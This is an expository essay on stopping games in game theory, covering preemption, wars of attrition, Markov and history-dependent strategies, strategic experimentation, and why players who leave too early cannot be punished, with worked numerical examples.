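# Commitment and history-dependent strategies in stopping games where an early exit cannot be punished

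## What is a stopping game, and what would a planner choose?

A stopping game is a dynamic game in which each player makes a single decision: when to stop. Stopping is normally final. Two firms in a shrinking market decide when to close, business partners decide when to leave a joint venture, and two animals facing each other over a carcass decide when to give way. In some applications, a player stops waiting and acts, as when a firm buys a new machine or a player takes the money on the table. In all these cases, an exit is a player's irreversible decision to stop. A player who breaks an arrangement in a stopping game often does so by leaving, which raises a problem that ordinary repeated games mostly avoid.

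### The parts of the game

Laraki, Solan and Vieille (2003), in *Continuous-time Games of Timing*, define a stopping game broadly enough to cover much of the literature. The game has a set of players, a discount rate for each player, and, for every group that might stop first, a function giving each player's payoff if that group stops first at date t. A player's simplest plan is a date to stop, which can be "never". Time may be continuous or divided into periods such as months.

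With two players, three functions for each player are enough to describe the payoffs. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, write L(t) for the payoff to the leader, who stops first at date t, F(t) for the payoff to the follower, who is still there when the other stops, and S(t) for the payoff to each if both stop together. The tie payoff S can decide how the game goes. Suppose a dollar lies between two players, and either may grab it at any time. In the version that Laraki and colleagues discuss, a lone grabber gets 1 and the other player gets 0, but if both grab together, each loses 1. Each player therefore wants to grab first, but not at the same moment as the other. If the tie payoff is instead half a dollar each, both grab at once.

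Stopping games differ in whether players see each other stop and whether they know each other's payoffs. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson call a game "noisy" if players see each other stop and can respond, and "silent" if each player must fix a stopping date at the outset and keep to it whatever the other does. In *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1986) assume that each firm knows its own cost but not its rival's. The longer the rival stays, the more each firm suspects that the rival's cost is low.

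### Games that end at the first exit, and games that go on

In the scramble for the dollar, the first exit ends the game for every player. Heller (2008), in *Perfect Correlated Equilibria in Stopping Games*, calls such games "terminating games" and uses "stopping game" for the wider class in which a player who stops becomes passive and the others play on. Many papers use the same name for both.

The difference matters less for computing equilibria than it seems to. Once a player leaves, the others face a smaller game. If we know what that game is worth to each of them, we can use that value as their payoff at the moment of exit and treat the larger game as if it ended there. Heller's proof uses this step repeatedly, adding one player at a time. *Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Exit Games with Singular Belief Dynamics* (2026) uses a similar reduction for two firms: once the problem of a firm alone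 in the market is solved, only the timing of the first exit remains to be determined. With many players, each exit leads to another, smaller game. *Interdependent Hitting Times* (2026) labels each stage of play by the set of survivors, who decide simultaneously whether to continue or leave for good. In the equilibrium it selects, exits come in waves, each starting when a random variable common to all players reaches the next threshold.

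Enforcement depends on what happens to the leaver's payoff. In Heller's definition, that payoff depends on chance and on what the players did while the leaver was still active, so the stayers can't change it afterwards. In the partnerships studied in *Strategic exits in stochastic partnerships* (Xu, 2026), partners who have left still draw some benefit as long as the others keep contributing. An exit also makes the partnership harder to run, so it may set off further exits, and a leaver therefore still has something to lose. Both kinds of game eventually reach an absorbing state, one that play can never leave, but in Xu's model the first leaver's payoff depends on how soon the others get there.

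### Preemption games and wars of attrition

In a preemption game, each player wants to stop just before the other. Park and Smith (2008), in *Caller Number Five and related timing games*, describe a variant of the dollar game in which the money on the table grows by one unit each period. Both players prefer a larger pot, but each wants to be the one who takes it. In a war of attrition, each player wants the other to stop first. An example is a committee that needs someone to take the minutes and sits in silence until one member volunteers.

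In a preemption game, the payoff from leading is higher than the payoff from following at the dates that matter, L(t) > F(t). Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson define a game of attrition as one where following gives a higher payoff than either leading or tying, and the payoff from leading falls over time. Each player would then rather wait if the other is about to stop, but a player who has to stop first would rather do it early.

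Many situations fit neither description. Park and Smith take their title from radio shows that give a prize to the caller with a particular number, so listeners want to be neither first nor last. Park and Smith see the same preference for a middle rank when people arrive fashionably late. Even two firms in a declining market need not be in a war of attrition. Laraki and colleagues point out that the definition fails if a monopolist's profits in that market move in cycles or stay above what the firm could earn elsewhere.

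The models have several origins. Mathematicians first studied duels, in which two shooters with one bullet each approach each other and aim better the closer they get. The RAND Corporation held a conference on duels in 1949. In 1969, Eugene Dynkin took the problem of when a single person should stop watching a random process and turned it into a game between two people with opposed interests. Models of attrition came from biology. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) wanted to explain contests that animals settle by display, without physical contact, and in which the one that continues longer wins.

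Economists studied both types in the 1980s. In *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), Reinganum modelled firms that choose when to adopt a cost-saving innovation. The first to adopt profits at the rival's expense, but adopting gets cheaper with time. In *Exit*, Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1985) found that the larger firm leaves a declining industry first when unit costs are equal. In *Estimating a War of Attrition*, Takahashi (2013) extended Fudenberg and Tirole's model of exit to more than two firms and applied it to American cinemas to measure how long theatres stayed open in the hope of outlasting their rivals.

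### Private timing and the planner's timing

The planner's timing is the set of exit times that a planner would choose for the players to maximise the sum of their payoffs. It need not be best for society, because the sum leaves out everyone else. For example, two shops may agree that one of them will close, which suits them both but leaves the street's shoppers with a monopolist.

An example shows why players depart from it. Suppose a partner who stays in a joint workshop for t years collects 10t − t² in total, and each of those years is worth 4 to the other partner. If the first partner considers only their own payoff, they leave after five years with 25. The sum of the two payoffs is 14t − t², which is largest at seven years. Leaving after five is therefore an early exit, meaning an exit before the planner's date. It raises the leaver's payoff by 4 and lowers the other partner's by 8.

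Staying can also hurt others. If the same player is a shop, and each year it stays open costs the shop across the road 4, the sum of their payoffs becomes 6t − t². This is largest at three years, so a shop that closes after five has stayed two years too long. The reason is the same in both cases. At the date that is best for the player who decides, waiting slightly longer barely changes that player's own payoff, so the change in the sum comes almost entirely from the others' payoffs, which the decider ignores. Players therefore leave too early when staying helps the others and too late when it hurts them.

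The gap between the equilibrium and what a planner would choose can be large. In Maynard Smith's contest, two animals compete for a prize and both lose something for every moment the contest lasts. In equilibrium each has an expected gain of zero, because their combined losses from waiting equal, on average, the whole value of the prize. The group would do best with a very short contest. Maynard Smith remarks that rational beings would agree to toss a coin, with the loser retreating at once. A planner would choose the same timing, but the agreement works only if the loser is willing to leave. In the game with the growing pot, players are tempted to stop too early. The payoffs sum to the pot, so a planner would let it grow for as long as growth outweighs the loss from waiting.

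These examples treat the other players' exit dates as fixed. In a game that continues after an exit, one player's leaving may also change when the others leave. A partner in Xu's model who is thinking of quitting has to consider whether the rest will carry on, but only because the benefit a leaver keeps depends on it. The partner still ignores how quitting affects the others' payoffs.

### Strategies, memory and threats

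Whether the players can close this gap by themselves depends on what they can base their strategies on. Suppose three partners share a workshop lease and have agreed not to leave before June.

The state is the set of facts that still affect future payoffs. In the workshop, these are this month's orders and the names still on the lease. A Markov strategy depends only on the state: a partner leaves whenever orders fall below twenty, regardless of what happened before. A history-dependent, or non-Markovian, strategy may also depend on how the state came about. For example, a partner might stay if the first departure came in June as agreed, but quit if it came in March, even though the orders and remaining names are the same.

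In a game that ends at the first exit, players have very little history to use. While the game is running, every player has continued so far, so only the date and the outcomes of chance can vary. Heller's formal definitions reflect this by making players' past actions an input to strategies in general stopping games but not in terminating games.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a profile of strategies in which nobody gains by deviating after any history, including unexpected ones. In the workshop, the plans for what to do after a March departure must be best replies in March, even if all three partners were sure that nobody would leave then. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, define a Markov perfect equilibrium as a subgame-perfect equilibrium in Markov strategies. In the workshop, it could be a list giving the order level at which each partner leaves for each set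 of remaining names, with every entry a best reply to the others. They defend the restriction to Markov strategies partly for its simplicity and partly by the principle that "bygones are bygones", meaning that two situations with the same prospects should lead to the same play.

That principle excludes punishment for its own sake, so the choice between Markov and history-dependent strategies matters a great deal here. It can also exclude too much, as in Laraki and colleagues' example of a three-player timing game with payoffs that do not change over time. The game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium in Markov strategies, not even an approximate one.

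A threat is credible if carrying it out is a best reply when the time comes. If two partners threaten to close the workshop should the third leave early, the threat is credible only if orders are by then so low that they would want to close anyway. Heller gives a general reason to doubt threats of punishment, which is that punishing a deviator may leave the punishers worse off than not punishing. Subgame perfection, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, rules out equilibria that rest on threats that are not credible.

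One way around the problem is commitment, a binding restriction that a player places on their own later choices before play reaches them. For example, a partner might sign in January to pay a share of the rent until December, whether or not he is still using the workshop. Thomas Schelling, who made commitment a central topic of game theory, gave the example of a general who burns the bridges behind his own troops so that the enemy knows they will not retreat (*Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory*, Nobel Prize, 2005). A commitment works only if undoing it is impossible or would leave the player much worse off.

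Simply being able to fix a date in advance can change the result of a timing game. In Reinganum's model, firms commit to their adoption dates and, in equilibrium, adopt at different times. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, removed this commitment and found that if the gain from preemption is small enough, there can be an equilibrium in which both firms adopt late and at the same time, which is their best symmetric outcome.

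### One equilibrium, or the only one

Implementing the planner's timing means making it an equilibrium outcome. This doesn't guarantee that the players will follow it, because the game may have other equilibria. *Exit Incentives for Carbon Emissive Firms* (2025) gives an example in which two firms each leave when a randomly moving variable first reaches some threshold. If the firms differ in a certain way, there are exactly two equilibria of this form. In each, one firm uses a high threshold and the other a low one, with the roles swapped between the two. Only one equilibrium solves the planner's problem, so the firms could end up in the other, where the wrong firm leaves first.

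Full implementation is stricter, since it requires the planner's timing to be the only equilibrium outcome. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on mechanism design, Eric Maskin gave the first general answer, in 1977, to the question of when one can design rules that make every equilibrium optimal. In stopping games, even the weaker aim of making the planner's timing one equilibrium outcome is often hard, and a result that achieves it may still leave the players to find the right equilibrium.

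Schelling observed in 1956 that agreements usually hold because cheating today destroys future opportunities for agreement that are worth more than the gain from cheating. The theory of repeated games later made this precise, with strategies that punish a deviation in subsequent rounds. Schelling also thought that people who will not meet again could create something similar by dividing one large bargain into consecutive parts, with each side continuing only while the other does. The Nobel Prize survey mentions firms that shrink their capacity step by step in a declining market. Neither idea fits a final exit well, because a firm that closes its only plant does so in one step and may have no further dealings with the firms it leaves behind. If a player breaks an agreement about timing by leaving, it is unclear who could enforce the agreement, or how.

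## What can history-dependent strategies achieve when nobody leaves for good?

Repeated games show how much a threat can achieve when players cannot leave the game. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the other gets S, where T > R > P > S. In a single round, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both get P although both would prefer R.

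### Grim trigger

The same two players now meet repeatedly, with no known last round. Each values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. We can read δ as patience or, as Andres (2023) does in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, as the probability that the game continues after each round. Under the second reading, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ).

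Grim trigger is a simple history-dependent strategy: cooperate as long as everyone has cooperated so far, and after any defection defect forever. A player who faces it can cooperate in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ). Or the player can defect now, collect T once and then get P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or one half. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham work through the same example in *Discounted Repeated Games*, then increase T to 10, which raises the threshold to 7/9. The threat is credible because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single round. If each player expects the other to defect, neither can do better by cooperating.

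The payoff S does not appear in the condition because the calculation assumes the other player is certain to use grim trigger. Andres also considers a player who thinks the other is equally likely to use grim trigger or to always defect. With S = 0 and the other payoffs as above, that player needs a discount factor of at least 0.6 to cooperate. In Andres's laboratory experiments, raising S led to more cooperation, even when the players could talk to each other first. Grim trigger makes cooperation an equilibrium outcome, but mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and people seem to worry about it.

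### The folk theorem and penal codes

The folk theorem extends the argument beyond the prisoner's dilemma. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player when the player responds as well as possible. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that two sufficiently patient players can reach, in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each of them more than the minimax payoff. With more players, the theorem also requires the feasible payoffs to vary in enough directions that the group can reward players for carrying out punishments they might otherwise skip. An earlier theorem by James Friedman doesn't need this condition, because the players threaten only to return to an equilibrium of the single round, as in grim trigger, but it covers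 fewer outcomes. The game also has to be open-ended. If the players of a prisoner's dilemma know which round is the last, nobody can punish a defection in it, so both defect there, then also in the round before, and so on back to the first.

The punishments can be simple. Abreu (1988) showed in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* that n players need only n + 1 paths of play: the path they intend to follow and one punishment path for each player, which together make up a penal code. Whenever a player deviates from any of these paths, play moves to the start of that player's punishment path. Abreu proved that each player has a worst subgame-perfect equilibrium (in pure strategies) and that a penal code built from these equilibria can support every path that any equilibrium can support. The same punishment therefore works for small and large deviations. Players can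 sustain a plan if the worst future that the others can credibly impose on a deviator outweighs the gain from the most tempting deviation.

### Searching together

Joint experimentation is closer to the stopping game than the prisoner's dilemma is, because it has a date at which the players ought to stop. In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) studied players who each choose between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky option of unknown quality, a choice economists call a two-armed bandit. The risky option is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. Each player sees what the others try and what they get, and anyone can switch between the options at any time.

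Results are therefore a public good, and each player is tempted to leave the experimenting to the others. Bolton and Harris also identified an opposing force, the encouragement effect. A player may experiment today because a good result would make the others more optimistic and so lead them to experiment later, producing information that the first player can use.

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, simplified the model enough to solve it explicitly. In one of their examples, oil companies can drill at an old field or at a new site. A good site yields finds at random times, at an average rate of λ per company, and a bad site yields nothing. The first find proves to everyone that the site is good. Until then, the companies' shared belief p that the site is good falls as they drill there, twice as fast with two companies as with one.

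Suppose the old field pays 1 a year and a good new site pays 2 a year on average. Let λ be 0.1, so that a company drilling at a good site makes a find every ten years on average, and let the discount rate r also be 0.1. A company that drills at the new site expects 2p a year instead of 1, so drilling costs it 1 − 2p. In return it has a chance λp of a find, which would raise its income by 1 a year forever, a gain worth 1/r. Since r and λ are equal, this return comes to p. At the belief where stopping is best, nothing else counts, so a lone company stops when 1 − 2p = p, at a belief of 1/3. A planner in charge of two companies counts the gain from a find twice and stops when 1 − 2p = 2p, at 1/4. The general formula in Keller and colleagues gives the same numbers. With μ for r/λ, g for the average payoff of a good risky option and s for the safe payoff, the planner's cutoff for N players is

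p*(N) = μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs],

which in the example is 1/(N + 2).

If the companies start with a belief of 1/2 and find nothing, their belief falls to 1/3 after about 6.9 company-years of drilling and to 1/4 after about 11. Companies that stop at 1/3 give up on a good site half the time, compared with a third of the time for companies that follow the planner and stop at 1/4.

### Why Markov strategies fall short

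In this game the state is the belief p, so a Markov strategy specifies how much to drill at each belief. Suppose two companies both plan to drill until the belief reaches 1/4. Just above that point, each pays about 1/2 a year to drill and produces information worth about 1/4 to itself and about 1/4 to its rival. Each would therefore rather stop, and a rival using a Markov strategy can't punish it for stopping. Stopping even benefits the company in another way, because the belief falls more slowly when only one company drills, so the rival drills for longer and does the other company's share as well. Keller and colleagues proved that every Markov perfect equilibrium of the game is inefficient.

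In the only symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium, drilling stops when the belief falls to 1/3, the cutoff for a company drilling alone, however many companies take part. By the formula for this equilibrium, two companies in the example drill at full capacity only while the belief is above about 0.46, and between 0.46 and 1/3 they divide their effort between the two sites. The encouragement effect is missing here because a find proves the site is good, so the finder learns nothing more from anyone's later drilling. *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010) shows that the effect is present in all Markov perfect equilibria when a bad site also yields occasional finds.

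Taking turns helps somewhat. If the companies swap roles a limited number of times, one of them has to drill last, and it has no reason to continue once the belief falls below 1/3. With infinitely many, ever shorter turns, no company has a last turn, and Keller and colleagues found that drilling can then continue until the belief is arbitrarily close to 1/4. A company that shirks in such an equilibrium hurts itself, because the belief does not fall far enough for its rival's turn to begin. The companies then drill nearly as much as the planner wants, but too slowly, because they drill one at a time and the planner would have both drill at once.

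### Punishing a player who stops too early

Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, let the players use history-dependent strategies in a more general version of the game. Payoffs from the risky option can arrive in lumps, as oil finds do, or have a diffusion component, which is a continuous random fluctuation around an average that is higher when the option is good. The players can change their actions only at the start of each period, and the theorems concern what happens as the periods become very short.

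In the equilibria that Hörner and colleagues construct, play is in one of two modes. In the normal mode, everyone uses the risky option as long as the belief is above a cutoff close to the planner's. If one player deviates, play moves to the punishment mode, in which everyone uses the safe option unless they are almost certain that the risky one is good. A further deviation keeps play in the punishment mode. Otherwise, a public random draw each period determines whether play returns to normal.

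The other players punish a deviator by no longer experimenting, which deprives the deviator of their results and leaves about what a lone player could earn. No punishment can be harsher, since any player can ignore the others and experiment alone. At beliefs below the lone player's cutoff, the threat is credible because a player who expects no experiments from the others does best by playing safe too. At higher beliefs, players may have to hold back even though they would rather experiment, and they are willing to wait because play may later return to normal.

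Just above the planner's cutoff, a player who knows that stopping would end the whole search weighs the results of all N experiments against the cost of one. The planner weighs the benefit of one experiment to all N players against the same cost. With identical players the two calculations agree, so the player's interest coincides with the group's. This works only if the others can credibly stop even after good news and there is a fair chance of good news. Otherwise the player loses little when the others stop.

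A diffusion component that carries some information about the risky option satisfies both requirements. It constantly moves the belief up and down in small steps, with good news about as likely as bad. After a small step up from the planner's cutoff, the belief is still below the lone player's cutoff, where the threat to stop is credible. By playing safe for a period of length Δ, a player saves an amount proportional to Δ but gives up future value that shrinks more slowly, roughly in proportion to Δ^(3/4). If Δ is one ten-thousandth, for example, Δ^(3/4) is one thousandth, which is ten times as large, and the ratio grows as the period gets shorter. Hörner and colleagues conclude that with an informative diffusion component, however weak, equilibria come arbitrarily close to the planner's timing once the periods are short enough.

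### When news comes in jumps

If all news comes in lumps, what the players can achieve depends on how far one success raises the belief. Without a success, the belief slips below the cutoff and the search ends anyway, so the threat to stop matters only after a success. A large jump may then take the belief to a point where the deviator would happily experiment alone. The lowest belief at which any equilibrium can keep the search going solves

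Nλ(p)[C(j) − s] − (N − 1)λ(p)[A(j) − s] = r[s − m(p)].

Here λ(p) is the expected rate of successes from one player's risky option, j is the belief after a success, C(j) is each player's payoff from cooperation at that belief, A(j) is a lone player's payoff at the same belief, and m(p) is the expected payoff of the risky option. The left side is the deviator's loss, which is the value of N chances of success followed by cooperation minus the value of N − 1 chances followed by punishment. The right side is the cost the deviator saves.

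The planner's cutoff solves this equation only if the second term is zero, meaning that a success at that cutoff does not lift the belief above the lone player's cutoff. This never happens if successes arrive at least N times as often from a good option as from a bad one. If the ratio is lower, players who are patient enough can achieve the planner's timing.

Conclusive news is the opposite extreme. After an oil find, everyone drills at the new site forever, whatever happened before, so C(j) and A(j) are equal and the equation reduces to the lone player's problem. In the example with two companies, a company that idles at a belief of 1/4 saves 1/2 and gives up only its own chance of a find, worth 1/4. No equilibrium, history-dependent or not, keeps the companies drilling below 1/3 when periods are short. The equilibria with endless turn-taking have no counterpart in a game with periods. History-dependent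 strategies still make the search faster, because they can keep both companies at full capacity almost down to 1/3. This was hard for Hörner and colleagues to prove, because the lack of any punishment near the end might have made the arrangement unravel, as it does in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

The table compares the beliefs at which experimentation stops in the oil example and in two cases that Hörner and colleagues computed for five players. In both of their cases, a good option yields successes five times as often as a bad one. The case in the last column also has a weak diffusion component.

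| Who decides | Two players, conclusive finds | Five players, jumps only | Five players, jumps and diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | 0.25 | 0.270 | 0.27 |
| Best history-dependent equilibrium | 0.33 | 0.399 | 0.27 |
| Symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium | 0.33 | 0.450 | 0.40 |
| Lone player | 0.33 | 0.455 | 0.45 |

In the middle column, a success at the planner's cutoff would raise the belief from 0.27 to about 0.65, well above the 0.455 at which a lone player stops. Punishment is then too weak to sustain the planner's timing. At a belief of 0.45, where the symmetric Markov players give up, the best history-dependent equilibrium still secures 52.5% of what joint search could add to a lone player's payoff.

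### How much to blame on the Markov restriction

Hörner and colleagues attribute the inefficiency that earlier papers found to the Markov restriction, arguing that nothing else has changed. The players have the same payoffs and information as in the earlier models, and they reach the planner's timing once their strategies can depend on past deviations. These strategies are fairly simple, since after any history all players, including the deviator, do the same thing. But players must act differently at the same belief depending on whether someone has deviated, which the "bygones" principle that Maskin and Tirole defend rules out.

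The argument is convincing for payoffs with a diffusion component. For conclusive news it is only partly right, since dropping the Markov restriction speeds up the search but does not prolong it. Hörner and colleagues also warn that other ways of dividing time into periods might give different results, and we can infer little from their theorems about players who can react only slowly. It is also unclear whether people would find these equilibria. Hörner and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment on the exponential model by Hoelzemann and Klein (2020), in which subjects did not play the best equilibrium but took turns, much as players do in the simpler Markov equilibria.

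### What the punishment needs

The punishment works only if the deviator is still in the game. A company that goes back to its old field still watches the new site and would return if the others' results were good enough, so it loses something when they stop drilling. The others must also be able to change their actions in response and change them back later, because the prospect of resuming the search makes a long punishment bearable for them. The folk theorem for repeated games assumes both conditions, and both hold in the search game because a switch to the safe option is never final. If a switch were final, the others could stop only by giving up the risky option for good themselves. And if the leaver's payoff no longer depended on anything they did, they could not punish the leaver.

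## Can leaving too early be punished, and can staying too long?

When the first exit ends the game for everyone, as in the scramble for the dollar, a player who leaves too early takes a payoff and the others have no later move to respond with. If a player stays too long, the game is still running, so the others can react and may be able to punish the delay.

### What players can remember

While such a game is running, players can base their decisions only on the date and past chance events. In *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, Riedel and Steg (2014) therefore consider only histories in which nobody has stopped. In *Two-Player Nonzero-Sum Stopping Games in Discrete Time*, Shmaya and Solan (2004) define a strategy as the player's probability of stopping at each stage if the game has not already ended.

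Such strategies can still depend on history, for example by using the date. The three-player game of Laraki and colleagues has no Markov equilibrium, but it has an equilibrium in which each player stops with probability 1/2 at times 0, 1, 2 and so on, and never in between, even though the payoffs are the same at every moment.

Players can also use past chance events in place of a public lottery, as in *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz, 2026). In one part of the proof, at most one player at a time stops with a small probability, and earlier random events determine which player it is. The paper proves that a stopping game with any number of players has an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating, as long as chance keeps supplying new information, as endless coin tosses would. Three-player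 games don't need this condition, but the question is open for games with four or more players without it.

Players can remember that someone should have stopped and did not, so they can respond while that player is still in the game. However much they remember, they cannot respond to an exit, because nobody moves after one.

### Why memory cannot protect the planner's date

Suppose the planner wants everyone to stay until date T. Let V_i(t) be player i's expected payoff at date t if everyone keeps to this plan, and let L_i(t) be player i's payoff from leaving alone at date t.

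If player i leaves at some date t before T while the others keep to the plan, the game ends and player i gets L_i(t). The others may have prepared all sorts of responses for later dates, but each response applies only if nobody has stopped yet, and player i just has. Changing the responses therefore leaves L_i(t) as it is. It also leaves V_i(t) as it is, because that payoff depends only on what happens when everyone follows the plan. The planner's date can thus be an equilibrium outcome only if

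L_i(t) ≤ V_i(t) for every player i and every date t before T.

If the inequality fails for one player at one date, that player gains by leaving, and the others cannot punish the exit. When chance affects the payoffs, the inequality must hold in every situation that can arise before T, because a player can plan to leave in just those situations where leaving is better than staying.

The planner's date is not a Nash equilibrium, even though players in a Nash equilibrium can rely on threats that they would not carry out. Nash equilibrium requires only that nobody gains by deviating from the plan, so the argument does not depend on whether threats are credible. The only way to hurt a player who is about to leave early is to leave even earlier, which also breaks the plan.

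The inequality is necessary but may not be sufficient, because the player who has to leave at date T may prefer to stay. Memory can help because the other players' strategies can change the payoff from waiting beyond T.

### A pot that grows too slowly

Suppose two players watch a pot of money that is worth 8 at date 0 and grows by 25% a period, to 10, 12.5 and then 15.625 at date 3. At dates 0, 1 and 2, either player can stop the game. A player who stops alone takes 75% of the pot and the other gets 25%. If both stop at the same date, or if nobody has stopped by date 3, they split the pot equally. The players don't discount the future. A planner would wait until date 3, which gives each player 7.8125.

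At date 2, a player who leaves alone gets 75% of 12.5, or 9.375. This is more than 7.8125, so the inequality fails. It holds at the earlier dates, where a player who leaves alone gets only 6 at date 0 and 7.5 at date 1, but the failure at date 2 leads both players to stop at those dates too. At date 2, each player does better by stopping whatever the other does, so both stop and get 6.25. Waiting at date 1 is then worth at most 6.25, less than the 7.5 from leaving alone, so both would stop at date 1. That makes waiting at date 0 unattractive as well, so they stop immediately and get 4 each.

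| Date | Pot | Leaving alone | Left behind | Each, if both stop | Each, if both wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 9.375 | 3.125 | 6.25 | 7.8125 |
| 3 | 15.625 | – | – | 7.8125 | – |

The last column accounts for what the players do at later dates. In every row, a player gets more from leaving alone than from waiting together, and more from stopping together than from being left behind. Every Nash equilibrium of this game ends at date 0, and the players lose almost half of what they could have had.

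Faster growth would make waiting possible. Suppose a lone stopper takes a share s of the pot and the pot grows by a fraction g each period. At the last date before the split, waiting gives each player half of a pot that is 1 + g times as large, so the inequality becomes s ≤ (1 + g)/2, or

g ≥ 2s − 1.

With s = 0.75, waiting until date 3 is an equilibrium only if the pot grows by at least 50% a period. At 50%, the pot would be worth 8, 12, 18 and 27, and leaving alone at date 2 would pay 13.5, the same as waiting for the split. Stopping together earlier is also an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to stop now gets half the pot by stopping too and only a quarter by waiting. This is true at any growth rate, so growth can make the planner's timing an equilibrium but can't make it the only one.

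Dividing the final pot differently would not keep both players in the slower game. Each can get 9.375 by leaving alone at date 2, so keeping both in would take 18.75, and the final pot is only 15.625. With more players, the pot has to grow faster to keep everyone in. If three players split the pot at the end and a lone stopper still takes 75%, the pot has to grow by 125% a period.

The problem also gets worse if players can stop more often. Suppose the pot grows by 50% a year but players can take it in any week. A player who stops a week before the split gives up less than 1% growth and gets three quarters of the pot instead of half. In the search game of Hörner and colleagues, shorter periods helped because the others could respond sooner. Here the others cannot respond, so a shorter period only reduces the growth a player gives up by leaving just before the end. Riedel and Steg make the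 related point that many timing games in continuous time have no equilibrium in pure strategies, because there is no next period to which a threat could apply.

Better information can help, however. Suppose that the pot of 12.5 at date 2 will either double to 25 or halve to 6.25 with equal probability, so that it is still worth 15.625 on average at date 3. If the players learn at date 2 which will happen, the planner wants them to wait after good news and stop together after bad news. After good news, leaving alone pays 9.375 and waiting pays 12.5. After bad news, both want to stop. At dates 0 and 1, the plan is worth 9.375 on average to each player, more than the 6 or 7.5 from leaving alone. The planner's timing is therefore an equilibrium outcome without any threats.

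Without such news, the players have to change the payoff from leaving, for example with a deposit that an early leaver forfeits. They have to agree on this before anyone is tempted to leave early.

### Making a player leave

Shmaya and Solan give an example in which the players are tempted to stay. Either of two players can stop the game at any stage, and the payoffs are the same at every stage. If player 1 stops alone, player 1 gets −1 and player 2 gets 2. If player 2 stops alone, player 1 gets −2 and player 2 gets 1. If they stop together, player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets −3. If nobody ever stops, both get 0.

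The planner wants player 1 to stop alone, since the payoffs then sum to 1 and no other outcome gives a positive sum. Player 1 would rather that nobody stopped. But player 2 can threaten to stop later, and player 1 would then lose twice as much as by leaving now. Shmaya and Solan show that every approximate equilibrium includes this threat. Player 1 almost certainly stops before some stage N, and if player 1 did not, player 2 would stop after that stage with probability at least one half. If that probability were lower, player 1 would lose less than 1 on average by never stopping, and so would stay.

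All approximate equilibria give the players payoffs close to −1 and 2. Player 2 can always wait to see whether player 1 stops and, if not, stop alone and get 1, so the game almost certainly ends. Player 1 can guarantee at least −1 by stopping at the first stage. Only an outcome in which player 1 nearly always stops alone satisfies both players. The threat therefore brings about the planner's outcome, or comes arbitrarily close to it, and player 2 almost never has to carry it out.

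Shmaya and Solan use Nash equilibrium, which leaves open whether player 2 would really stop. If player 1 is never going to stop, player 2 has a reason to, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. But if player 1 seems about to stop, player 2 would rather wait for the payoff of 2, and would lose 3 if both stopped at the same moment.

Having player 2 stop with a small probability nearly resolves this. Suppose player 1 plans to stop at every stage, and player 2 stops with a probability of 1% at every stage. Player 1 then loses 0.99 on average by stopping now, but would eventually lose 2 by never stopping. Player 2 would gain only 0.05 on average by never stopping, which avoids a 1% chance of getting −3 instead of 2. The same calculation applies at every later stage. The threat is therefore credible except for an error that we can make as small as we like, though not zero.

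The example also shows a limit on punishments for staying. Player 2 can make player 1 leave by threatening a loss of 2, but player 1 loses only 1 by leaving, and player 2 cannot reduce player 1's payoff any further after that. In a game like this, no threat can push a player's equilibrium payoff below what the player could get by leaving at once.

### A war of attrition worked out

In a war of attrition, the planner usually wants someone to leave sooner than the players do. Suppose two players compete for a prize worth 10, and staying costs each of them 1 per unit of time. When one leaves, the other gets the prize and the costs end.

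In a symmetric equilibrium, both players choose their exit times at random. Each is willing to do so only if they are indifferent between leaving now and staying a moment longer. Lecture notes that Jeremy Bulow originally wrote express this by setting the cost of staying equal to the prize multiplied by the rival's exit hazard, the rate at which the rival leaves given that they are still there. In this example, 1 = 10λ, so each player's hazard is λ = 0.1.

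A player with this hazard would hold out for 10 units of time on average. The contest ends when either player leaves, which happens at a combined rate of 0.2, so it lasts 5 units on average. By then the two players have together spent 10, the value of the prize. About one contest in seven lasts longer than 10 units, and by then each player has spent more than the prize is worth. They carry on because they can't recover the money they have spent, and they face the same choice as at the start.

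If the players value the prize differently, the equilibrium also tends to give it to the one who values it less. Suppose the prize is worth 20 to Anna and 10 to Ben. Ben is indifferent only if Anna's hazard is 0.1, and Anna is indifferent only if Ben's hazard is 0.05. Anna therefore leaves first two thirds of the time. A planner would have Ben leave immediately.

Other equilibria avoid the waste. In one, Ben leaves at once and Anna never leaves. Ben can only lose money by waiting if Anna is going to stay forever, and Anna should stay if Ben is about to leave. Both statements remain true if Ben has unexpectedly stayed for a while, so the equilibrium is subgame-perfect. Anna doesn't need to remember anything or change her behavior to punish Ben for staying, because he loses money while he waits.

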